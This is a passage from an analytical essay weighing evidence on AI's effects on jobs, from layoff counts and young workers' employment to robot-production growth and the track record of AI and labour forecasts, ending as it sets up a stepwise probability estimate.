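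The daily figure is the best guide to obsolescence, since someone who uses a chatbot three times a year is hardly closer to being replaced. Even regular users of AI may spend little time using it. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Of their firms, 69% used AI, but the executives' own use averaged 1.5 hours a week, or about 4% of a 40-hour week.

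### Employment and layoffs

In November 2026 the US unemployment rate was 4.0% and the labour force participation rate was 61.8%, according to International Business Times' *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November*. The number of people who want a job but aren't looking, and so don't count as unemployed, fell by 547,000 that month, to 5.5 million. Adding these people to the 6.9 million unemployed, and to the labour force of 170.5 million, gives a broader rate of

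(6.9 + 5.5) / (170.5 + 5.5) ≈ 7.0%

Labour force participation has fallen by 0.8 percentage points since January 2025. At that pace, it would reach 58.3%, the economists' median forecast for 2050, around the end of 2034. But economists attribute at least part of the fall to retirements and tighter immigration, and 22 months is too short to establish a trend.

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 American layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026 that companies attributed to AI, about 5,000 a month. The count omits jobs that companies left unfilled, and it includes cuts that they may have made anyway but blamed on AI. It also depends heavily on what employers choose to announce. In a separate count, the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 AI-related cuts in May 2026 and 1,265 in October. The figure rose again to 20,992 in November, according to International Business Times'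 *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026). AI's abilities can't have fallen and recovered within six months, so these swings must come mostly from employers' plans and explanations.

Goldman's economists also modelled the net effect without relying on companies' explanations. They estimated that, as of June, AI was reducing employment in the affected industries by about 11,000 jobs a month. At that rate, it would take 13 years to remove jobs equal to 1% of the labour force.

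Surveys of employers suggest similarly small effects. Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026) reports a survey of more than 8,000 employers in 13 countries by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Among firms that use AI, 11% had cut staff in the past year, compared with 12% of firms that don't. Only 9% of the AI users that cut staff said AI had played a major part, or about 1% of all AI users (0.11 × 0.09). When the Census Bureau asked businesses how AI had affected their total employment over six months, 95.7% of the answers were "no change", and increases slightly outnumbered decreases.

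Some occupations have changed much more than the national figures, which have barely moved. Infobae reports a Goldman estimate that American call-centre employment is 39% below its earlier trend.

Executives expect AI to have larger but still modest effects soon. In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, executives expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%. According to 24 Chasa's *Парадоксът на 2026* (2026), a later version of the survey, with almost 9,000 executives in seven countries, found that AI had raised annual productivity growth by only 0.2% over the past three years and had left employment essentially unchanged.

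### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence that AI is already displacing workers concerns those aged 22 to 25. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll software provider. They compared employment in occupations highly exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, with employment in less exposed ones. They controlled for shocks to each firm so that falling sales at one company, for example, would not distort the comparison.

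*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* reported in August 2025 that young people's employment in AI-exposed occupations had fallen 13% relative to other occupations. The gap was 16% in the November version and 19% in the August 2026 revision, which covers millions of workers up to June 2026. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

The 19% decline is relative to less exposed jobs, and only about half of it is a fall in employment. According to The Indian Express' *Entry-level employment falls 19% in most AI-exposed jobs, Stanford study finds* (2026), young people's employment fell by about 11% in the most exposed 40% of jobs and grew by 10% in the rest. Since 0.89/1.10 is 0.81, employment in the exposed jobs ended up 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with the rest.

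Employers adjusted mainly by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing them or cutting their pay. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where AI mostly helps people do their own tasks. This is what one would expect if AI were replacing beginners, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's effect.

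Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for the same damage in unemployment. They used the government's household survey for June, July and August 2026, when new graduates look for work. Recent graduates' unemployment rate did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. Including recent graduates who wanted a job but were not looking made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either.

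These findings are compatible if graduates who can't get into exposed occupations find jobs elsewhere, as the 10% growth in less exposed occupations suggests. A graduate who trained as a programmer but now manages a restaurant isn't counted as unemployed, though she may earn less and not use her degree.

Three other studies that Karger and colleagues summarise also make the evidence harder to interpret. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) found similar declines among young workers in Denmark, but the declines were not linked to whether a firm had adopted generative AI. If AI had caused them directly, firms that use it should have cut junior jobs more than firms that don't. The Danish result is the strongest evidence against a direct effect, but it isn't conclusive. A firm might stop hiring beginners because it expects to use AI later, or because it has lost customers to a competitor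 that already uses it.

Gimbel and colleagues (2025) found that the mix of occupations across the whole American labour market, grouped by exposure to AI, was broadly stable. Their result rules out a large movement of people out of exposed work, but figures for all ages could easily hide a fall limited to the youngest workers. Davis (2026) found that employment in highly exposed sectors had lagged behind the rest of the economy since late 2022, while wages there had not fallen. Steady average wages are weak evidence that AI is harmless, because an employer that stops hiring low-paid beginners raises its average wage without giving anyone a pay rise.

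### How a hiring slump could produce the same pattern

A slump in hiring would hurt young workers first, whatever its cause. Suppose employers in one occupation have 100 workers aged 22 to 25, and each year 25 graduates join and 25 workers turn 26. If employers then hire only 20 graduates a year, the group shrinks to 95 after one year and 80 after four, though nobody has lost a job. The number of experienced workers hardly changes in that time. A 20% cut in hiring is therefore enough to produce a gap about as large as the one in the payroll data.

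American employers added 491,000 jobs a month in 2021–22, 166,000 in 2023–24 and only 9,700 in 2025, when erratic trade policy discouraged hiring, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). Interest rates began to rise steeply in March 2022, eight months before the release of ChatGPT. Higher rates particularly hurt companies that rely on borrowed money or investors to grow, many of which are software companies whose staff work in occupations exposed to AI. The fall in jobs for junior programmers after 2022 could therefore be due to AI, expensive borrowing or excessive hiring during the boom.

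Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations and found that the gap remained when they left out technology firms and computer occupations, and when they allowed for remote work and exposure to higher interest rates. It also kept widening until mid-2026, long after rates had peaked. InfoCom's *Stanford* (2026) explains that the relative employment of young workers in exposed jobs had returned to about its pre-pandemic level by November 2022. The later fall took it below that level, so it can't just be the end of a temporary boom.

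Other checks weaken the case that AI caused the gap. The gap narrows when the researchers control for education. Occupations that employ many graduates are often the ones exposed to AI, and they would fall behind if graduates were struggling for some other reason. Some of the gap also opened before generative AI was widely available, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records. Comparing workers within a firm doesn't fully rule out other causes, because a company short of money might postpone hiring junior programmers but still need a receptionist.

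AI has probably reduced the hiring of beginners in some occupations, since the gap has widened for so long and is largest where AI replaces human tasks. But nobody has shown how much of the 19% is due to AI, and the Danish result is a good reason not to assume that most of it is.

### Why deployment lags behind capability

Small effects in 2026 would not be surprising even if AI eventually transforms work, because businesses took decades to make good use of earlier technologies. Electricity is the standard example. The economic historian Paul David found that electrification raised productivity in American factories only in the 1920s, about four decades after electricity became available, according to 24 Chasa.

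In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. At first, owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept everything else. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own small motor, which let them arrange the machines in the order of the work instead of along the shaft. That often required a new building, and few owners would abandon a factory that still made money.

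Many companies now use AI the way those owners used the first motors. An insurer might give its claims staff a chatbot to draft letters but keep the same forms, approvals and departments. To do without most of those staff, it would have to redesign the whole process, connect its records and decide who is responsible when the AI wrongly refuses a claim. Transformer adds that sensitive work requires trust, which takes time to establish.

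If AI took as long as electricity did to have its main effects, they would arrive around 2062, counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022. For them to arrive by 2046, businesses would have to adapt in about 60% of the time they took with electricity. For them to arrive by 2036, businesses would have to adapt in about a third of that time.

Software agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, may well spread faster than motors did, because companies already have the computers and internet connections they need. An agent that can use ordinary office software doesn't need a new building, and might fit into existing teams as what Tawil calls a "drop-in remote worker". Developers can also improve an agent after a customer has adopted it, whereas a factory owner who wanted a better motor had to buy a new one. AI use among employees has grown quickly, from 21% in 2023 to 52%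 in May 2026 in Gallup's polls. The share of businesses using AI has risen by about seven percentage points in the year since the Census Bureau broadened its question. At that rate, it would reach half by mid-2030.

These figures show how fast companies try AI, though, and factories also installed electric motors long before they rearranged their machines. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that changes in people and organisations, more than AI's capability, will set the pace of its effects. They regard AI as transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. Their argument doesn't require progress to slow down, so someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's dates for superhuman AI researchers could still agree with them about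 jobs.

The main objection is that old organisations may not need to change, because new ones can replace them. A start-up insurer built around AI would have no departments to reorganise, and if it could sell the same policies for half the price, its competitors would have to follow or close. Tawil lists competition from such firms among the reasons to fear rapid layoffs. But the start-up would still need a licence, capital and customers who trust it to pay. Competition can probably shorten the lag a lot in advertising or software, where customers can switch within weeks, but much less in hospitals, schools and government, which rarely go out of business.

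### Robots and physical work

Even if AI agents took over all office work, much paid work would remain. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 60 million American jobs in 2023, about 40% of the total, in transport, food service, manufacturing, construction, repair, cleaning, farming and care support. Nurses, police officers and shop assistants also do a lot of physical work, so the full share of jobs that involve it is higher.

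So far AI seems to have increased demand for some kinds of physical work. Lichtenberg reports a Goldman estimate that construction employment linked to data centres has risen 319,000 jobs above its usual trend since 2022. This boost is temporary, since each job ends when the building is finished.

Factories have used robots since 1961, when General Motors installed the first one. According to the International Federation of Robotics, they had about 4.7 million in operation in 2024. Most of them weld, paint or move parts that always arrive in the same place, often behind a fence that keeps people out. Homes are much harder for robots because every kitchen is different and things get moved from day to day. Vacuum cleaners are the only household robots to have sold in the tens of millions. When the company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 household humanoid in October 2025, it planned to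 have a remote human operator guide the robot through chores it had not learned, whereas Dorr's figure of 25 cents an hour is for robots working without such help.

Driverless taxis are further along, and their history is useful because driving is a physical job in an unpredictable environment. Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, and by April 2025 it was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week, or about 36,000 a day. Uber was then arranging over 30 million trips and deliveries a day worldwide, roughly 800 times as many.

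The delay came largely from rare situations. A car that can handle an ordinary street must also cope with a fallen power line or a police officer waving it through a red light, and a mistake can kill someone. Companies also had to get permission to operate and expand city by city. Yet Waymo's rides grew fivefold in the year to April 2025. Someone judging the technology by its first successful drives would have expected this growth a decade too soon, but its share of trips in 2023 gave little sign of how fast it was about to grow.

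### A billion humanoid robots by 2036

Musk's forecast of more than a billion humanoid robots within ten years is specific enough to test against production figures. He called it "a conservative estimate", according to International Business Times' *5 Wild Tech Predictions Elon Musk Says Will Reshape The World*. Manufacturers shipped 19,100 humanoids worldwide in the first half of 2026. If they ship as many in the second half, the total for the year will be 38,200. Let *g* be the factor by which shipments grow each year. To reach a billion robots between 2027 and 2036, *g* must satisfy

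38,200 × (*g* + *g*² + … + *g*¹⁰) = 1,000,000,000

which gives a *g* of about 2.6. The table compares this with slower growth.

| Yearly growth in shipments | Shipped in 2036 | Total, 2027–2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 2.2 million | 6.5 million |
| 1.86-fold, like Tesla's car deliveries from 2012 to 2022 | 19 million | 41 million |
| 2-fold | 39 million | 78 million |
| 2.64-fold | 630 million | 1 billion |

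Tesla's deliveries rose from about 2,650 cars in 2012 to 1.3 million in 2022, one of the fastest expansions in manufacturing history. If humanoid robots grew as fast, there would be about 41 million, or 4% of Musk's figure of a billion. To reach a billion, manufacturers would have to make about 630 million in 2036 alone, seven times the world's current annual output of motor vehicles. At $10,000 each, that year's robots would cost $6.3 trillion.

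Even if total shipments reached 60,000 in 2026, the required growth would still be about 2.5-fold. Musk's answer is that robots will build more robots, so production will speed up as their numbers grow. This might sustain very rapid growth, but only if the robots could also mine the materials, make the chips and motors, and build the factories, since a shortage of any one of these would slow the rest.

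The forecast is therefore very unlikely to come true on time, but robots could still matter even if it misses by a lot. Musk expects each robot to do about five times as much work as a person. If he is right about that and shipments only double every year, 78 million robots would do the work of 390 million people, about a tenth of the world's workers. However, how much work each robot will do is as uncertain as the number of robots, and shipment figures don't measure it, since a robot may end up in a laboratory or a showroom.

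### What small effects today imply for 2036 and 2046

The data count against forecasts of a very rapid collapse in employment. For unemployment to reach 10%, the lower end of Amodei's range, by May 2030, about 10 million more people would have to become unemployed in 42 months. That is roughly 240,000 a month, or 22 times Goldman's estimate of AI's present effect. Yampolskiy's forecast of 99% unemployment by the end of 2030 would require more than 3 million a month, about 300 times Goldman's estimate. Either could still happen, but the change would have to begin very soon.

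Forecasts for 2036 or 2046 are much harder to test this way, because a small effect can grow. Suppose AI removes 132,000 American jobs in the year from mid-2026, based on Goldman's figure of 11,000 a month, and the yearly loss then grows at a constant rate. The table shows when total losses would reach half of today's labour force.

| Yearly job losses double every | Half the labour force displaced by | Losses in the year to mid-2030 |
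|---|---|---|
| Year | Late 2035 | 1.1 million |
| 2 years | 2042 | 370,000 |
| 4 years | 2054 | 220,000 |
| Never | After 2600 | 132,000 |

Every row starts from the same figure, so that figure can't show which row is right. There is also little reason to expect losses to grow at a constant rate. They might level off once AI has taken the easiest tasks, or displaced people might find new jobs as fast as they lose old ones. The table does show that someone who expects most human labour to be obsolete by 2036 should expect much larger job losses by 2030 than someone who expects it by 2046. Losses of 1.1 million a year, about 90,000 a month, would be hard to miss, but 30,000 a month could easily go unnoticed, since estimated American job growth was 3,000 in September 2026 and 144,000 in October.

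Job losses may also come in bursts. Joseph Briggs, a Goldman economist, finds that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*. If they do so again, job losses could stay small until the next recession even while AI becomes able to do far more work. A sudden rise in unemployment would then also be hard to interpret, because some of the jobs would have been lost in any recession and might come back afterwards.

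## How earlier forecasts turned out

Today's job losses are too small to show which forecast for 2036 or 2046 is right, but enough time has passed to check older forecasts. In the early 1960s, some leading researchers expected machines to match people within about 20 years, and they were wrong by decades. Since about 2021, most forecasters have instead underestimated AI's abilities. The best-known warnings about jobs have not come true on time.

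### How to score a forecast

A forecaster is *calibrated* if the things she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, the things she gives 20% happen about 20% of the time, and so on. The *Brier score* measures accuracy with a single number. If *p* is the probability she gave and *o* is 1 when the event happened and 0 when it didn't, the score for *N* forecasts is

(1/*N*) × Σ(*p* − *o*)²

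Suppose she makes three forecasts for next year:

| Forecast | Probability | Did it happen? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment stays below 5% | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| Driverless taxis open in her city | 70% | No | 0.49 |
| A recession begins | 20% | No | 0.04 |

Her score is 0.54/3, or 0.18. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The rule rewards honesty because, if she believes the chance is *p* but states *q*, her expected penalty is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which is smallest when *q* equals *p*.

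*The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) reports that in forecasting tournaments, the pooled forecasts of superforecasters scored 0.146 and those of ordinary participants scored 0.195. Scores from different contests are hard to compare because some questions are easier than others and one version of the scoring formula gives figures twice as large.

Three forecasts are far too few to show whether she is calibrated. Her 70% forecast failed, but three in ten such forecasts should fail. A single long-range forecast is even less informative. Suppose one person gives labour obsolescence by 2046 a 20% chance and another gives it 5%. If it doesn't happen, the result favours the second person by only 1.2 to 1, because they gave that outcome a 95% chance and the first gave it 80%. If it does happen, the result favours the first by 4 to 1, but one event can't show that 20% was the right number.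 The result would also come too late to help anyone decide in 2026 whom to believe.

### Predictions that machines would do people's work

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often date the sentence to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early AI predictions to their original sources, dates it to 1960. Simon was badly wrong on either date, since even in 1985 no computer could clean a house or hold an ordinary conversation. He had also predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40.

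Simon expected people to keep their jobs, however. In the same passage, he used the theory of comparative advantage to argue that people would still work in rough surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, and do some problem-solving and face-to-face services. People did keep their jobs, but machines never became capable enough to test his economic argument.

The mathematician I. J. Good came closer to predicting labour obsolescence. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years to develop, give or take a factor of one and a half, provided that anyone managed it within a century. He predicted that machines would then take over science and technology, and that people would no longer need to work. By 1970 he expected a machine far cleverer than any human in about 1994, 15 years later than his 1959 guess.

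Muehlhauser suggests two reasons for the early optimism. Some researchers thought that a program that could play great chess would have captured the core of human intelligence, and some expected to find out fairly easily how the mind works. Their methods turned out to work only on carefully simplified problems.

The most famous American figure on automation comes from *The Future of Employment* (2013), in which Frey and Osborne estimated that about 47% of US employment was at risk from computers. With help from machine learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not, then used these examples to train a statistical classifier that gave each of 702 occupations a probability of computerisation.

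Many people took the result as a forecast that machines would take nearly half of all jobs within 10 to 20 years. The researchers reply in the Oxford Martin School's *Automation and the future of work* that the study "wasn't even a prediction". They had estimated which jobs computers could do in principle, over an unspecified number of years, not how many jobs firms would automate.

If the popular version had been right, and jobs had disappeared at a constant percentage rate over 20 years, about a third of all jobs would be gone by now (1 − 0.53^(13/20) = 34%). An unemployment rate of 4% shows that those workers weren't all left without a job. But it doesn't test what Frey and Osborne claimed, since people can go on doing an automatable job for decades. Their claim had no date, so no employment figure could have proved it wrong, and the 47% doesn't help in judging when labour might become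 obsolete.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years. The website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) grades this prediction as a miss. The number of American radiologists grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024, and there is still a shortage.

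Those numbers show that his advice was bad, but they don't measure how well AI reads scans, which is what he predicted. Radiologists also choose the right scan for a patient, discuss results with other doctors and carry out procedures such as biopsies. If AI makes each scan quicker to read, doctors may also order more of them, just as the workshop's customers bought more chairs. A doctor who ignored Hinton and began five years of specialist training in 2016 would have qualified in 2021 and had little trouble finding work.

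### Predictions of what AI would be able to do

Grace and colleagues' surveys of AI researchers also asked when AI would reach 32 specific milestones, such as writing a high-school history essay. Alexander checked the answers in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*. The researchers surveyed in 2016 had expected six milestones too early and six others too late. Those surveyed in 2022 did much worse, as AI reached nine milestones sooner than they expected and none later. AI reached five of the nine with the release of ChatGPT, three months after the survey closed, although the median respondent had expected them to take between four and ten years.

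Superforecasters have predicted AI benchmark scores less accurately than AI specialists have. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who collected forecasts of these scores from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated progress the most. By the second year, machine learning researchers had become better calibrated, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

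A larger test was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. By 2025, 38 of the questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
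|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Treated as yes-or-no forecasts, the superforecasters' 2.3% for the Olympiad gets a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% gets 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible score.

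The four misses are stronger evidence against the superforecasters if they were separate mistakes. If the results were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. But the same advances in language models led to all four. If the results always occurred together, the chance would be as high as 2.3%. Some experts therefore regard the recent record as one big miss and expect forecasters to do better in future, according to Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten. Others think that the usual method, starting from historical rates and adjusting a little, works badly for AI.

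The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so they did not underestimate technology in general. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert predicted 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, but the typical individual in either group did no better than a rule that assumed no change or a rule that extended the current trend.

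People who already expected fast AI progress have done better at forecasting it. Epoch AI reviewed the forecasts that 421 people, mostly of this kind, made for the end of 2025:

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; a human expert scores 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
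| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecast was close on most of the benchmarks, but it was about half the true figure for revenue and three times the true figure for public concern. Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later, so accuracy on forecasts for the next year didn't show which group was right about the date.

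In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares a wider range of forecasts over 18 months. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and only the heads of AI companies overestimated it, though not by much. The table gives an example for each group whose figures he states in his text, and two of his own forecasts.

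| Who | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |
| AI researchers, surveyed in December 2024 | AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics around 2054 | September 2026 |
| Most members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel | An 80% time horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026 | April 2026 |
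| *AI 2027* scenario | The largest AI company has annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| Heads of AI companies | Various advances within six months | Six to 18 months |
| Todd | 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 94% by September |
| Todd | Leading AI companies reach $225 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | Probably too high |

Todd attributes his low forecasts partly to an error about percentages. On many benchmarks, a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a forecast that assumes equal steps in percentage points will be far too low. He also forecast a rate between the faster trend since 2024 and the older, slower one, but progress continued at the faster rate. He expected most of the economy to carry on as normal for a while, and so far it has.

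Forecasters on both sides also seem overconfident. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini asked his readers for 30 forecasts about 2027 and 2030, each as a range they were 90% sure would contain the answer. *AI forecasting retrospective* (Carlini, 2025) shows that on one question, about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that no possible answer falls inside more than half of them. If his readers were calibrated, about 90% of the ranges would contain the answer. Carlini found the same overconfidence on every question, both in people who expected AI to put everyone out of work and in those who thought it was a fad.

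### How the choice of forecasts changes the verdict

AI Forecast Ledger seems to contradict Todd. It lists 12 predictions, and only one of the five settled by August 2026 came true. The four misses were Hinton's prediction and three for 2025: that AI would write 90% of code, that it would become smarter than any human, and that it would join the workforce as agents.

The two verdicts are compatible because they cover different forecasters. The website collects the "loudest" predictions, which rarely come from people who expect something moderate. Most of Todd's forecasts come from surveys and panels, where taking a median or an average reduces the influence of extreme answers. Together, the two records suggest that the boldest forecasters expected too much, while typical forecasters expected too little.

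Scoring by strict deadlines also counts against bold forecasts. If the head of an AI company predicts something within six months and it takes 12, the website will record a miss, while Todd will call the forecast slightly optimistic. Someone deciding which career to train for would agree with Todd, since six months hardly matters over a working life, but someone who had bet on the deadline would have lost.

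The older record is also skewed, because modern writers quote Simon and Good far more often than their cautious colleagues. The field as a whole was much less wrong than its most famous members. Muehlhauser describes a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists in which only 27% expected human-level machine intelligence within 20 years, and 42% thought it would take more than 50.

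### Early abilities and late job losses

Judging by the recent record, AI seems to gain abilities sooner than most people expect, but job losses come later than enthusiasts expect. Abilities have arrived early over the past five years, but they didn't in the 1960s, and the forecasts of researchers surveyed in 2016 were not consistently too early or too late. The pattern also fits mental skills better than physical ones. The 2016 researchers expected AI to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, but it still couldn't when Alexander checked in 2023.

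The evidence on job losses is thinner. Hinton's advice and the popular reading of Frey and Osborne are only two cases, and both date from before ChatGPT. Businesses have bought and used AI sooner than expected. AI companies' revenue grew faster than almost anyone predicted, and most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, while Todd puts the actual figure at 5.7%. Total employment has barely changed, so enthusiasts may have been wrong mainly about how quickly use leads to layoffs.

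Even if AI abilities keep arriving earlier than forecast and job losses later, that doesn't settle whether most human labour will be obsolete within 20 years. Suppose AI and robots can do most paid work by 2032, and employers take another 12 years to replace the workers. Labour would still be obsolete by 2044, a year before Dorr's date.

Past delays don't tell us how late a longer forecast will be, because nobody has shown that errors grow in proportion to the length of a forecast. Todd estimates that advances company heads expected in six months took up to three times as long. If the same ratio applied to Dorr's forecast, which is 19 years away, obsolescence could come at any time between 2045 and 2083.

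Years without a collapse in employment are weaker evidence against a future one than they seem. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a collapse at 1% each year and another puts it at 5%. The first forecast implies a 90% chance of ten years without a collapse and the second implies 60%, so ten such years favour the first by only 1.5 to 1. If a collapse then came in the twentieth year, the first forecaster's average Brier score would still be an excellent 0.05, even though she had given the event that mattered only a 1% chance that year.

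The 2022 tournament was partly a test of whether short-run accuracy shows whom to trust about the distant future. So far it does not, because the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy scores and their views on risks by 2100 were all close to zero.

The superforecasters' own long-range answers were also hard to reconcile. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that they gave a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would agree by 2050 that AGI existed. Soon afterwards they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or transform the economy as much as that would. The definitions differ, but it's strange to give a lower probability for a date 20 years later.

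The number 20 is also suspect, because Simon and Good chose about 20 years around 1960 and Dorr chose 20 again in 2025. Alexander suspects that people often name a delay that sounds suitable for a hard problem, whatever the year. Between 2016 and 2022, AI researchers' dates for the typical milestone slipped by three years, half as much as they would have if the researchers had always given the same delay. This is a good reason to give little weight to a bare "20 years", but it doesn't show that Dorr's forecast is wrong. Good had no working system to extrapolate from, whereas Dorr can point to machines that already do some of the work.

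### AI systems as forecasters

In 2026, AI systems matched top human forecasters, known as superforecasters, on short-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute compares the two groups in a test called ForecastBench, using questions about how data such as share prices will change and about events that people bet on in prediction markets. In July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on the prediction-market questions.

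Forecasters also underestimated how well AI would do in the Metaculus Cup, a four-month forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants. In early July, Metaculus users gave an AI a 15% chance of winning, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. On 5 September an AI won, and other AIs came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the developer spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the winning AI.

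Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the ForecastBench comparison. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and come from superforecasters working largely alone, although they normally work in teams. Hatch's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* adds that the newer models answered none of the questions the human forecasters did, so the institute has to estimate how people would have done on the models' questions. Good Judgment has an obvious interest in the outcome, but these are real weaknesses. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn.

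The objections don't apply to the Metaculus Cup, where people and machines answered the same questions over the same months. But the people who enter aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, and luck plays a large part in any one contest. In its own spring tournament, Metaculus found that its professional forecasters still beat the AIs. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, compares the recent results to exhibition matches.

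Success over four months may not carry over to 20 years. Even the best forecasters become less accurate the further ahead they predict. In a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead about as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead, but 20 years is about 24 times as long as 300 days. ForecastBench includes questions that run for up to ten years, but it has existed only since 2024, so none of those has settled.

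Many of the most useful questions about labour are conditional, such as how many adults will have jobs in 2046 if AI can do all office work by 2030. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. Experts at the institute expect gradual improvement and are preparing a better test. They are also using Freeciv, a strategy game they can replay from the same position with one thing changed, to study whether AI can predict the effects of a decision.

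Agreement between forecasters is weak evidence that a long-range forecast is right. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, two AI systems gave a 7% and an 8.8% chance that the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%. All three may be right, but they may also share a mistaken assumption. One AI's reasoning was that halving colds in 14 years would be extraordinarily hard "without transformative AI acceleration". A forecast of employment in 2046 depends mostly on whether that acceleration happens, and both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

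## Turning the evidence into a probability

A forecaster who gives labour obsolescence by 2046 a 10% chance can show which assumptions the number depends on and how much it would change if one of them were wrong. She can't prove the number right, since nobody will know the outcome for 20 years. The usual way to reach such a number is to split the outcome into steps and estimate the probability of each, though this can make the final number much too low.

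### Splitting obsolescence into steps

In 2026, the research organisation RAND reviewed forecasting methods in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. The review treats capability, deployment, and measurable effects on jobs and productivity as separate stages. A forecast that most human labour will become obsolete has to cover all three.

For labour to be obsolete by 2046, four things must happen:

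- A: AI can do nearly all desk work more cheaply than people.
- B: Robots can do most physical work more cheaply than people.
- C: Firms deploy both so widely that few people can still earn a living by working.
- D: Law, war or a deliberate slowdown does not prevent it.

The probability of obsolescence is then

P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A, B) × P(D | A, B, C)

where the vertical bar means "given that". The third term, for example, is the chance of wide deployment in a world where the AI and the robots already work. To avoid counting a war several times, the forecaster should estimate A, B and C as if nothing interfered, and leave all interference to D.

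The table uses invented numbers for a sceptic and a believer.

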